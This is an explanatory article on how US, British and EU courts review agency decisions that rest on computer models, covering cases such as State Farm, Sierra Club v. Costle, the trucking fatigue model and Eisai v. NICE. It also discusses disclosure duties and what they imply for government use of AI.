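# How courts review government decisions that rest on computer models, and what that means for AI

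## How a court reviews a decision that rests on a computer model

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. That body is often an agency, a government body that makes rules or decisions under powers given by a statute. Its decision may depend on a computer model, which is a set of equations or rules that turns input data and assumptions into an estimate or prediction. Agencies use models to set pollution limits, forecast traffic on a planned road and decide which drugs a public health service will pay for. People who lose out under these decisions have challenged the models in court since the 1970s, and judges with no training in modelling have had to work out what they can reasonably demand. The judges' answers matter again now that agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in their decisions and write rules for the companies that build it.

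American environmental law at first used few models. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) reports that the statutes of the 1970s relied on technology standards. A factory had to match the performance of the best equipment in its industry, regardless of the effect on the river or the air, because hardly anyone could predict that effect. But Congress also set targets for air and water quality. Estimating whether a given cut in emissions would meet those targets required models, because future air quality can't be measured in advance.

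### The parts of a model

Suppose a company wants to build a factory with a smokestack 100 metres high. The agency must decide whether sulphur dioxide at a school two kilometres downwind will stay below a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic metre. A standard equation for smoke spreading from a chimney gives the concentration at ground level, directly downwind:

C = Q / (π × u × a × b) × e^(−H² / 2b²)

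Here Q is the amount of gas leaving the stack each second, u is the wind speed, and H is the height of the stack. The distances a and b describe how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically by the time it reaches the school. With 100 grams a second, a wind of 5 metres a second, a sideways spread of 130 metres and a vertical spread of 50 metres, the answer is about 133 micrograms, and the factory fails. If the vertical spread is 40 metres instead and nothing else changes, the answer drops to about 54, and the factory passes.

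The emission rate and the wind speed are data, and the formula is the equation. The two spreads are assumptions, meaning values that the modeller uses without measuring them for the case at hand. Engineers usually take them from experiments at other sites. The formula also rests on the assumption that the ground is flat. The 133 micrograms is the output.

An opponent can challenge the model at any of these points. The law professors McGarity and Wagner sorted thirty years of lawsuits against the models of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in roughly this way in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (2003). The company might argue that the wind readings come from a distant airport, are twenty years old, or leave out calm days. Parents might argue that the equation doesn't account for a hill behind the school. Either side can dispute the 50-metre figure.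 Either side can also challenge the output on the grounds that nobody compared it with measurements near a similar stack, that another model gives a different figure, or that the agency never explained how it got from the figure to its decision.

Some of these challenges are more likely to succeed than others. EPA's training module *The Legal Aspects of Modeling* notes that challenges to data rarely succeed, since courts tend to leave such technical choices to the agency. Assumptions are harder to review. McGarity and Wagner observe that good past data are often missing, so modellers rely on theory or even on policy, for instance when they assume that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose. A judge may ask whether the evidence contradicts that assumption, but Congress left the agency to decide how cautious to be where the evidence runs out.

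### From a proposed rule to a court

US agencies make many rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, gives interested members of the public a chance to comment, and issues the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose (Pierce 2026, *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*). According to the EPA module, if a model supports the rule, the agency must tell the public that it is using the model and let people comment on the model's assumptions and algorithms.

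Opponents normally can't sue over a model until the agency relies on it in a final action, which ordinarily means one with direct consequences for the person who complains. A model alone has no such consequences. When the tobacco industry challenged EPA's assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke, a federal appeals court rejected its claim that the assessment was final action, as McGarity and Wagner recount. Congress had told EPA to study indoor air but had given it no power to regulate it. The industry could have challenged the same assessment if EPA had used it to support a binding limit.

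Judges normally consider only the administrative record, which is the documents and data the agency had when it made its decision. They do not hold a new trial on the science, so a critic who wants the court to see a rival calculation has to submit it while the agency is still taking comments.

The agency must also defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let the managers of a utility company profit from shares they bought while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission relied on principles it mistakenly thought courts had already established, so in 1943 the Court rejected the order without considering whether a better argument might support it. The Commission then reached the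 same result by reasoning from its own statute and its experience with such companies, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new decision.

A court judges an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, and disregards reasons first offered in court. This rule is stricter than the one judges apply to other institutions. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons. *Chenery Unmasked* criticises the rule for being categorical, because late reasons are sometimes sensible. For models, though, the strictness is useful, because an agency that could defend its model with tests run after it was sued would have little reason to test it before.

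### The *State Farm* test

US courts must by law set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the modern meaning of those words comes from a case about seatbelts. In 1977 the federal car-safety agency ordered manufacturers to fit either airbags or automatic belts, expecting airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent, most of which drivers could detach and leave detached. The agency decided that it could no longer predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. It weighed that against a cost of about $1 billion and cancelled the requirement, and insurers sued.

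Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Supreme Court that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule normally fails if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
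- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

The test is narrow, and the court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. In the smokestack case, a judge may not reject the agency's decision just because she would prefer 40 metres to 50. But the decision is open to challenge under the second heading if the agency never mentioned the hill, and under the third if it ignored contrary readings from a monitor at the school.

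The car-safety agency lost because it never discussed the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. Lawyers defending the decision offered reasons against that option in court, but the justices refused to consider them. All nine justices agreed on this point, but they split five to four on automatic belts. The majority accepted that the agency could distrust surveys showing that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, because the people who bought those cars were not typical drivers. But it did not accept "substantial uncertainty" as a sufficient reason in itself. The agency had overlooked that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again, so inertia favours its use. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, found the agency's explanation adequate and thought a new administration was entitled to weigh costs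 and benefits according to its own philosophy.

*State Farm* governs only part of a case. Bolinder (2026) stresses that a court must decide whether the statute gave the agency the power it used before it reviews the agency's reasoning. The test's future is also not quite secure. The Supreme Court relied on the duty to explain a change of position as recently as 2025, but Pierce thinks that justices who hold closely to statutory text could make a good case for overruling *State Farm*. In 1935, when the Court last applied the "arbitrary and capricious" test before the 1946 Act, it accepted a plausible theory from the agency's lawyer as enough. Pierce hopes the justices will leave the test alone, because a duty to produce reasons and evidence slows changes in policy from one president to the next. The first *Chenery* decision also weakens the textual argument, because it came three years before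 the Act and meant that a lawyer's theory was no longer enough for at least some agency decisions.

British courts ask whether the public body stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure (including fair consultation) and made a decision that a rational authority could have made. They recognise no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and fairness often impose one. The EU treaties require EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and the EU courts check for manifest errors of assessment.

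### *Sierra Club v. Costle*

Two years before *State Farm*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed a very large model in this way. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations. The Clean Air Act is stricter on new plants than on old ones because, according to a teaching case from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011), refitting an old plant is expensive, whereas engineers can design a new one with pollution in mind. EPA's first standard, in 1971, allowed 1.2 pounds of the gas per million British thermal units of heat, and a utility could meet it just by burning low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress told the agency to require a percentage reduction as well. That meant using scrubbers, which spray an absorbent chemical into the exhaust.

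In September 1978 EPA proposed a uniform 85 per cent cut in sulphur dioxide. Its final rule, in June 1979, set a sliding scale under which plants had to remove 90 per cent, but could remove as little as 70 per cent if their remaining emissions stayed under 0.60 pounds. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, wanted the full cut everywhere. The utilities argued that plants burning high-sulphur coal could not achieve 90 per cent.

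EPA defended the scale with a model that projected the country's electricity industry in 1995. The model used the costs of building and running power stations to find the cheapest mix of plants that would meet demand, assuming that utilities always choose the low-cost option. The runs suggested that a stricter standard might not make the air any cleaner, which the Sierra Club called a "perverse hypothesis." Scrubbing adds to the cost of a new plant, and the more new plants cost, the longer utilities keep their old, dirty ones and the less they run the new ones. The extra pollution from the old plants can cancel out the reduction in pollution from the stricter standard.

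| EPA's forecast for 1995, with conventional wet scrubbers | Sliding scale, 70–90% | Uniform 90% |
|---|---|---|
| National sulphur dioxide emissions | 20.6 million tons | 20.6 million tons |
| Coal-fired capacity | 533 gigawatts | 521 gigawatts |
| Scrubber sludge | 50 million tons | 55 million tons |
| Extra annual cost over the old standard | $3.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Cost per ton of sulphur dioxide removed | $1,161 | $1,323 |

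The national totals did not show how emissions differed by region. EPA forecast that the East would emit 300,000 tons less under the sliding scale than under the uniform cut, and the West 200,000 tons more. Tonnage also doesn't measure air quality, which, as the court acknowledged in a footnote, depends as well on stack height, wind direction and the distance to where people live. The National Research Council describes environmental regulation as a chain of models running from human activity to emissions, concentrations, exposure and harm. EPA's forecast covered the step from activity to emissions, and the smokestack equation covers the step from emissions to concentrations.

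The court first considered EPA's legal authority and found that the Act permitted a sliding scale. It then admitted some sympathy with the Sierra Club about the model. Judge Patricia Wald wrote that such models are "at best imperfect and subject to manipulation" and that a slight change in a key assumption can change the results drastically. EPA's Administrator, Douglas Costle, had publicly made the same point, adding that utility managers might not choose the cheapest option.

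The Sierra Club complained that EPA had set future oil prices too low and the growth of nuclear power too high, and the agency reran the model with both figures changed. This time the uniform cut produced lower emissions than EPA's rule, by 100,000 tons, or about half a per cent of the original national forecast. EPA replied that removing those tons would cost $1.8 billion, and kept its rule. The court accepted that answer. It also accepted the model's assumption that utilities would choose the cheapest option, because the judges could hardly think of another assumption about utilities that anyone could put into a computer.

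The weakest part of EPA's case was its timing. The agency ran the model in three phases and tested the 70 per cent floor only in the third, after the comment period had closed in January 1979. It also introduced dry scrubbing in that phase, a newer and cheaper technique that it wanted to encourage. At the hearing, its lawyer had no good answer to why the floor was 70 per cent and not 67 or 72. The judges conceded that the rulemaking was "by no means a neat and tidy proceeding" and that a second round of comment might have been wiser, but they let the rule stand. The public had debated sliding scales from the start, and the model's structure had barely changed. The Sierra Club's objections to the third phase were nearly the same as its objections to the first two, and the figures for wet scrubbers alone supported the rule.

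EPA won on every point. The D.C. Circuit examined how the agency had used the model, but did not run the model itself or choose between rival forecasts. An agency must explain its assumptions and methods, answer each objection with reasons, and show a rational connection from the inputs, through the assumptions and results, to the conclusion. Wald named the "safety valves" that make such a method acceptable: the agency discloses the data and assumptions to the public, accepts and considers comments, admits uncertainties, and keeps responsibility for the decision with itself "rather than the computer".

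Litigants have since disputed what each of these conditions requires. Public exposure might mean publishing a written description of the model or releasing a copy that critics can run. Considering comments might take a sentence or a new set of calculations. The rational connection can fail when an agency applies a model to a place or substance it does not suit, or compares its plan with an unrealistic projection of what would happen without the plan. An agency can admit uncertainty and still rely on the figure that favors its position. Judges vary in how closely they examine these questions, since the Supreme Court said in 1983 that a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. If the agency loses, the court may only require it to explain itself again (a remand) or may cancel its decision (vacatur). EPA met the last of these conditions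 easily in 1979 because its Administrator could say in public where he distrusted his own model. That condition is harder to meet when software decides thousands of individual cases and no official looks at most of them.

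## What US agencies must disclose about a model, and when

The Administrative Procedure Act does not expressly require an agency to publish the data, studies or models on which it bases a proposed rule. Judges added that duty in the 1970s, reasoning that people can't usefully criticise a rule without seeing the evidence behind it. The timing of disclosure also matters, because critics usually can't respond to evidence released after the comment period.

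### Cement plants and smoked fish

The duty to disclose goes back to the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). In August 1971 EPA proposed limiting new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into them, and it adopted the limit that December. EPA said its tests of existing plants showed that the limit was achievable. The manufacturers did not get the details of those tests until April 1972. One of them gave the details to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed emission controls for cement plants. EPA had reported 0.202 pounds per ton for a test run at a plant in Pennsylvania. Striker concluded that the sampling was faulty and that the true figure was about 0.404, well over the limit.

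The court sent the record back so that EPA could answer him. EPA added his analysis to the file but wrote no answer, so the court sent the case back again. It held that an agency should generally disclose the basis of a rule when it proposes the rule, and should not rely on data that "[to a] critical degree, is known only to the agency". The court allowed for deadlines, because Congress had given EPA only 90 days to finalize the proposed standard and EPA ran a second set of tests during that time. An agency in that position should release the information as it becomes available and take comments on it, even after the rule is final. EPA's lawyers also argued that the tests were not the main basis for the limit, but the court held EPA to the reasons it had published.

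Four years later, the federal appeals court in New York (the Second Circuit) reached a similar result in *U.S. v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977). After several cases of botulism from fish, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required companies smoking almost any species of fish to heat it to 180°F for half an hour, or to 150°F if it was saltier. Nova Scotia, which smoked whitefish, had warned that such heat would completely destroy some kinds of fish, and a federal fisheries bureau had asked for separate requirements for each species. The FDA kept the general rule and never showed the industry the research behind it. When the government sued Nova Scotia in 1976 for ignoring the rule, the company challenged the rule in its defence and won. The court wrote that agencies do not have "quite the prerogative of obscurantism reserved to legislatures", meaning that they have less freedom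 than legislatures to leave the basis for their rules unexplained.

These cases were about test results and laboratory research. With a model, publishing the data is not enough, because two modellers can get very different answers from the same data.

### The truck drivers' crash-risk model

For about sixty years, long-haul truck drivers in the United States could drive at most 10 hours between rest periods. In 2003 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration raised the limit to 11. It also let drivers restart their weekly limit of 60 hours on duty by taking 34 hours off, which could add up to 17 working hours to a week. The D.C. Circuit cancelled that rule in 2004 because the agency had ignored drivers' health. The court also doubted the agency's model, which treated driving as no more tiring than resting. In 2005 the agency adopted the same two changes again, supported by a revised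 model. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and its challenge became the main part of the D.C. Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007).

The agency's calculation ran in three stages:

1. A simulation of trucking companies produced drivers' schedules under each version of the rules, and the cost of each version to the industry.
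2. A fatigue model turned each schedule into an estimate of how alert the driver would be, and then into a risk of crashing.
3. The agency put a money value on the crashes that each version would avoid and compared it with the cost.

The revised fatigue model included, for the first time, the extra risk from hours spent driving. The agency commissioned a study of more than 50,000 truck accidents between 1991 and 2002. For each hour of driving, the study gave the share of fatal truck crashes in which the driver was fatigued.

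| Hour of driving | Share of fatal truck crashes with a fatigued driver |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1% |
| 10 | 4.4% |
| 11 | 9.6% |
| 13 and beyond | 25% |

The agency adjusted these figures before using them in the model. It plotted the 25 per cent figure, which covered all crashes from the thirteenth hour onwards, at hour 17. It then fitted a smooth cubic curve to all the points and used the curve to estimate a new risk for each hour. Finally, it divided each hour's risk by the average risk for hours 1 to 11 and used the result as a multiplier in the fatigue model.

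In the accident data, the risk more than doubles between the tenth hour and the eleventh, but in the agency's model it rises by only 30 per cent. The curve accounts for this difference, since dividing both hours' risks by the same average doesn't change the ratio between them. With the last point plotted at hour 17 instead of hour 13, the curve reaches 25 per cent four hours later and is therefore lower at hour 11. Public Citizen redrew the curve with that point at hour 13 and got a risk for hour 11 close to the study's own figure. Separately, dividing by the average made the eleventh hour look less dangerous by comparison, because the average already included that hour's high risk. Using these multipliers, the agency concluded that a 10-hour limit would be "considerably less cost-effective" than an 11-hour one.

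The public learned of the curve, the point at hour 17 and the division only when the agency published the final rule. During the comment period, critics had an earlier version of the accident study, which showed the risk for each hour as a plain bar chart. The agency argued that nobody could claim surprise, because the model was an update of the 2003 version and the court had complained that the old one left out time at the wheel. The D.C. Circuit answered that critics could foresee that the agency would add this effect, but not how it would calculate it. An agency may use new data to check an earlier result without reopening comments, so long as its method stays the same. This is why EPA could run its power-station model after comments closed in *Sierra Club v. Costle*, where the model's structure had barely changed. The trucking agency, by contrast, had changed its method to fix a defect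 the court had pointed out.

The agency also lost on a second ground, which earlier disclosure alone would not have fixed. It did not explain, in the final rule or the analysis published with it, why the last point belonged at hour 17. At the hearing, the agency's lawyer said that drivers in crashes after the twelfth hour had been driving for about 17 hours on average. That might be a sensible reason, but the court disregarded it because it came after the fact. The court objected only that the agency had given no reason for dividing by the average, and took no view on whether doing so was good statistics.

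The model also left out fatigue, other than from lost sleep, that builds up over a long working week. The agency said the average driver would not regularly work the longest hours, yet it had counted economic benefits from the many drivers who would.

The court cancelled the 11-hour limit and the 34-hour restart, and left the rest of the rule in force. The drivers' association that gave the case its name had challenged other parts and lost on all of them, including a new requirement that drivers who split their rest spend at least eight hours in a row in the truck's sleeping compartment.

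### Studies with lines blacked out

A year later the court had to decide whether an agency can disclose only part of a study. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the use of radio frequencies, wanted to encourage internet access over electric power lines. The lines give off radio energy, and amateur radio operators feared it would drown out their signals. The FCC adopted a rule in October 2004 after concluding, based partly on five field studies by its own engineers, that the risk of harmful interference was low. It released the studies that December but blacked out passages that it described as preliminary results and staff opinions.

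In the D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the operators' association won access to the full studies. The judges read the hidden passages in private and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the methods. They held that an agency may not rely on a study and hide the parts that may contain contrary evidence or explain how the engineers got their data. The FCC could still say that it found parts of a study unconvincing. The duty covers the studies on which an agency relies, not every paper its staff write.

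The case also depended on the FCC's assumption about how quickly the signal fades with distance from the line, which it needed to estimate interference without measuring it everywhere. The FCC used 40 decibels for each tenfold increase in distance, which makes the signal 100 times weaker at 30 metres than at 3 metres. With 20 decibels it would be only 10 times weaker, and more equipment would break the emission limits. The association submitted three British studies that supported a figure closer to 20. The FCC dismissed them in a sentence, saying that it had received no new information with a "convincing argument" for a change. It also relied on new computer modelling by another federal agency that it had never put in the record. The court told the FCC to release the studies it had withheld for comment, and to justify the 40 decibels or choose another figure, but the rule stayed in force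 in the meantime.

### Showing that the secrecy did harm

A challenger must show both that the agency withheld something and that the secrecy mattered, because the Act requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error". The D.C. Circuit asks which parts of the material the challenger objects to and how it would have responded. That response must amount to a "credible challenge" to the rule, but the challenger does not have to prove that the agency would have changed its mind. Public Citizen easily met this test because by then it had the model's method and could show the judges a different curve.

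This test is harder to meet while the material is still secret. The radio operators' association could not say what was wrong with passages it had never read. But the FCC had left some headings visible above the blacked-out text, including "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines). The D.C. Circuit accepted that the association had something useful to say on that subject. The association might well have lost if the heading had been hidden or the judges had been unwilling to look at the pages themselves.

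### Does the statute support the duty?

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, agreed in the radio case that precedent required the FCC to release the studies, but he thought the precedent was wrong. The Act lets an agency's notice either set out the proposed rule or describe its subject. He wrote that the Act's notice-and-comment provisions do not require an agency to publish its technical studies.

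Kavanaugh relied on *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978, five years after *Portland Cement*. The D.C. Circuit had found an agency's procedures inadequate in a rulemaking about the environmental effects of nuclear fuel and its waste. The Supreme Court reversed, and said that the Administrative Procedure Act sets the most procedure that courts may require of agencies making rules. Kavanaugh also complained that courts, through the disclosure duty and an increasingly demanding *State Farm* test, had turned a simple and speedy procedure into a "laborious, seemingly never-ending process".

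Judge Judith Rogers replied for the majority that no statute supported the extra procedures in *Vermont Yankee*, whereas the Act itself gives people the right to comment. She reasoned that because the FCC had chosen to make its rule by notice and comment and to rely on the studies, letting people comment only on the parts it liked best would defeat the purpose of inviting comment. Rogers and Kavanaugh both cited Richard Pierce's treatise on administrative law. Kavanaugh cited it to show that *Vermont Yankee* had put the duty in doubt, and Rogers to show that the duty was defensible if limited to studies an agency actually relies on.

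Judge David Tatel offered a different statutory basis. The Act requires courts to review "the whole record", and an agency that withholds part of a study gives the court only part of the record. Tatel's argument is closer to the text than Rogers's. Under it, judges would see the full study, but critics would not necessarily get it in time to respond.

The disclosure duty is more vulnerable to being overturned than the *State Farm* test, because the Supreme Court created that test and still applies it. Even if the justices agreed with Kavanaugh, EPA would still have to disclose the basis for many of its air-pollution rules. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to make EPA summarise, when it proposes such a rule, the data behind it and the methods used to obtain and analyse them. Most other agencies are under no such provision, so their duty depends on how courts read the Administrative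 Procedure Act.

### Freedom of information and the OMEGA model

Tatel pointed out that an agency can keep a study out of the record by declining to rely on it. A critic who wants to see a model that the agency put aside can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for an agency's records, whether or not the agency used them to make a rule.

EPA's OMEGA model forecasts which technologies carmakers will add to their vehicles to meet a greenhouse gas limit, and what those technologies will cost. EPA had used it for every such limit since 2010, published five versions, and given the latest one to anyone who asked. In August 2018, EPA and the federal car-safety agency proposed freezing the limits at their 2020 level until 2026. EPA relied on the car-safety agency's model for this proposal, although about four months earlier it had told the White House budget office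 that the model consistently overestimated costs. Two environmental groups asked for the current version of OMEGA, but EPA refused to release the model's central program.

The groups won in the Second Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2020). EPA had relied on an exemption for internal deliberations, which protects officials' freedom to give frank advice, so the court looked for where OMEGA might contain anyone's opinions. The model takes in spreadsheets of data on vehicles, technologies, fuel prices and the limit under study. Its central program tries combinations of technology on each company's cars until it finds the cheapest way to meet the limit. Other programs sort the data beforehand and tidy up the results afterward. EPA's views about the future were in the spreadsheets, which it had already released. The central program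 did the same calculations on every run, and the court compared it to "a specialized calculator".

EPA objected that releasing the program would reveal which analytical tools it was considering, such as one that predicts how car buyers respond to prices. But the last published version already contained that tool, and the spreadsheets included a switch for it, set to off.

The court limited its ruling to the evidence about OMEGA. It accepted that algorithms "may well reflect policy judgments" about which data matter, and that the exemption might then apply. It distinguished a 1993 case in which a court had protected programs that a researcher kept rewriting as her hypotheses changed. This reservation could matter for AI because training determines how much weight a machine-learning system gives each kind of data. An agency could therefore argue that the program itself contains the kind of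 judgments that were in OMEGA's spreadsheets.

The groups made their request in August 2018 and won in court twenty months later, on 1 April 2020, long after the comment period had closed. The two agencies issued the final rule that same month. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the appeals court declined to speed up its formal order, and the district court gave EPA ten days after that order to hand over the program. The groups had wanted a faster order so that they would have more time to study the model before deciding whether to ask EPA to reconsider the rule. Freedom-of-information law covers models that the duty to disclose does not, but requesters may get them too late to use in comments.

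### Executive Order 14303

President Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on 23 May 2025, moved federal policy towards earlier release. It tells agencies to publish the data, analyses and models behind "influential" scientific information, including the models' source code where applicable. Information is influential if the agency reasonably expects it to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The order also restricts the defence that EPA tried with OMEGA. Employees may not use the exemption for internal deliberations to withhold a model behind influential information unless the head of the agency approves in writing.

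The order has wide exceptions. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*, lists exceptions for national security, personal information and confidential business information, and notes that agencies need to publish only "to the extent practicable". Each agency also decides what counts as influential. The order arguably does not cover a model that an agency set aside, as EPA did with OMEGA in 2018, because the agency did not use it to produce anything influential. Like most executive orders, the order creates no right that an outsider can enforce in court.

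The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) gave the president's science office 30 days to issue guidance on the order and agencies 60 days to report progress. The science office issued its guidance that June. The Justice Department's *New Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"* told the officials who handle information requests that agencies must publish some scientific information without waiting for a request. An agency that follows this reading would release a model's code at about the time it uses the model, which is earlier than the environmental groups got OMEGA and more than Public Citizen got in 2005.

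### Models that belong to a private company

Agencies also buy or license models from companies that want to keep the code secret. The trucking agency, the FCC and EPA did not defend their secrecy on that ground, so these decisions do not settle how far a company's trade secrets would excuse an agency from disclosure. In the radio case, the D.C. Circuit noted that the FCC had raised no other concern about confidentiality, which suggests that a real trade secret might have led to a different ruling.

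Freedom-of-information law offers a model's critics little help. It exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court read "confidential" broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A company that keeps its code private and gives it to an agency on a promise of secrecy has a good chance of keeping it from critics. Courts have also been reluctant to make agencies collect material they do not hold. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (2002), the D.C. Circuit refused to make EPA obtain and publish the raw data behind published studies of air pollution and health.

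The duty to explain a model is harder to avoid. The trucking agency lost because it never said why it plotted a point at hour 17, and it would still have lost if a contractor had drawn the curve and refused to discuss it. An agency that licenses a secret model therefore needs to know enough about the method to describe and defend it in public. It can sometimes show confidential material to the parties under an order that forbids them to share it, as the federal rail regulator does with the freight records in dispute in *CSX v. STB*. But even a good description of the method does not let a critic change an assumption and see how the result changes. US courts have mostly accepted descriptions and data, whereas the English Court of Appeal, in *Eisai*, required a public body to hand over a version of its model that the drug company could run.

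## Access to a working copy in British, Dutch and EU courts

An executable model is a working copy that outsiders can run with their own inputs. The English Court of Appeal ordered the release of one in *Eisai*, a 2008 case about drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Dutch judges have focused more on the choices and data behind the software, and the EU courts on whether an affected company could understand and respond to the calculation.

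### The Alzheimer's drug model

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their price. Local health bodies must normally pay for a drug that NICE recommends, and doctors prescribe much less of a drug that it doesn't recommend. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. NICE generally accepts a drug that costs up to about £20,000 per QALY, looks for special reasons to accept one that costs between £20,000 and £30,000, and rarely accepts one that costs more.

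Eisai sells the Alzheimer's drug donepezil. To judge the drug's value, academics at Southampton built a model in an Excel spreadsheet, which NICE's staff later amended. It estimated when patients would need full-time care, with and without the drug, and what that meant for costs and quality of life. Longworth and Wailoo (2009), in *Donepezil, Rivastigmine, Galantamine and Memantine for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, give the average results for a patient with mild disease:

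| | Without donepezil | With donepezil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £13,912 | £17,825 | £3,913 |
| QALYs | 2.23 | 2.29 | 0.061 |

Dividing the extra cost by the extra QALYs gives £63,749 per QALY, allowing for rounding. The gain of 0.061 QALYs is worth about 22 days in full health. Because the gain is so small, adding four days to it would cut the cost per QALY by about £9,000.

NICE's own staff had already lowered the figure substantially by changing assumptions. The High Court's *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (Nice)* (2007) records a first estimate of about £94,000 for patients with mild to moderate disease. Assumptions more favourable to the drug reduced it to £54,000, and limiting treatment to moderate disease reduced it to between £31,000 and £38,000. In November 2006 NICE recommended donepezil and two similar drugs for moderate disease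 only. Eisai wanted to try its own changes to the assumptions.

### Why a read-only copy was not enough

NICE offered a "read-only" copy to every organisation it consulted. Eisai asked for one in February 2005 and got it the same day. Three weeks later it asked for a working copy, and NICE refused. NICE's technical witness told the appeal panel that a user could run the read-only copy, follow the formulae and see how it calculated the cost per QALY. But the user could not do a sensitivity analysis, which means varying an assumption to see how much the result depends on it. This was the main complaint of Professor Caro, one of Eisai's experts, who had created the model that Southampton adapted.

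English law requires a public body that consults people to tell them enough for "an intelligent response". NICE argued that it had done so, pointing out that the Southampton report had 70 pages on the model and its assumptions and that Eisai had sent detailed criticisms. One of these, an 18-page critique, did not mention the lack of a working copy. NICE also said that checking the model was its own job, not that of a company with money at stake. Eisai lost on this point in the High Court but won on another, about discrimination.

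In *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE)*, the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on disclosure. Lord Justice Richards wrote that the refusal to release a working copy put companies at "a significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of the model". NICE had pointed to how much it had already disclosed, but Richards wrote that this "cuts both ways", because it also showed how important the exercise was.

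NICE objected on practical grounds that releasing working copies could add two to three months to an appraisal and cost money. Richards accepted that this might happen but gave it little weight because the process was already long, and this appraisal had taken almost three years. He wrote that if fairness requires release, a court should be "very slow" to let administrative inconvenience prevent it.

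The judges rejected the confidentiality argument because there was hardly any secret to protect. The read-only copy already contained all the relevant information. Southampton regarded the model as confidential, but its contract with the health secretary did not require confidentiality. *NICE Aricept court ruling* (PharmaTimes, 2008) reported that the judges thought it would be "very surprising" if a model that the government had commissioned and paid for were withheld from the people it consulted. NICE also had no evidence that Southampton would have refused permission if pressed.

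The judgment does not give everyone a right to a working copy of every government model. *A model consultation?* (Dedman and Brasted, 2009) quotes Richards as saying the case applied "well established principles to the particular context". In that context, the model was central to the decision and NICE had promised an open process.

### What the working copy revealed

The court gave the organisations 42 days to comment once they had the working copy. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to hear an appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*. NICE released the Alzheimer's model in November 2008, and five organisations sent comments. Longworth and Wailoo, who reviewed the comments for NICE, agreed that four corrections were needed:

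1. The model used the rate at which patients move into full-time care as if it were a probability. The two differ slightly, since a constant rate of 0.2 a year gives a probability of about 18 per cent over the year, not 20. Correcting this changed the cost per QALY for mild disease by less than £600.
2. The model treated differences between patients, such as age, as if they were uncertainty about the drug. With this and the first error corrected, the cost per QALY was £84,659 for a patient aged 64 and £55,779 for one aged 74.
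3. The model gave less weight to costs and benefits in later years, as is normal, but started doing so at inconsistent dates. Correcting this alone reduced £63,749 to £60,607.
4. The model added a quality-of-life benefit for treated patients who stayed out of full-time care, but counted those patients in the untreated group. Correcting this alone gave £61,060.

With all four corrections, the figure for mild disease ranged from about £51,700 to £77,500 depending on age, still far above NICE's limit. For moderate disease, a single figure of £31,550 became a range of £28,600 to £41,000. NICE left its guidance unchanged.

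Southampton, peer reviewers and NICE's staff had all missed these errors in their checks, which weakens NICE's argument that outsiders had no good reason to test the model. Some were arguably visible in the read-only copy, since users could follow the formulae. But only someone with a working copy could correct a formula and see whether the mistake mattered.

The review was also narrow. NICE checked only whether the spreadsheet matched the description its committee had received, and excluded assumptions that the committee had accepted. Much of the companies' dispute was about those assumptions. Eisai and its partner Pfizer complained in a press release, *Mild Alzheimer's Patients Continue to be Denied Treatment*, that the model gave patients the same chance of dying each year whatever their age, and relied on six-month trials when longer ones existed. They had also submitted a rival model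 in which treating mild disease saved money, but NICE did not use it. The companies did not appeal again because NICE had promised an early review, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Last NICE Word on Alzheimer's Meds* (2009). In 2011, after that review, NICE recommended the drugs for mild disease too.

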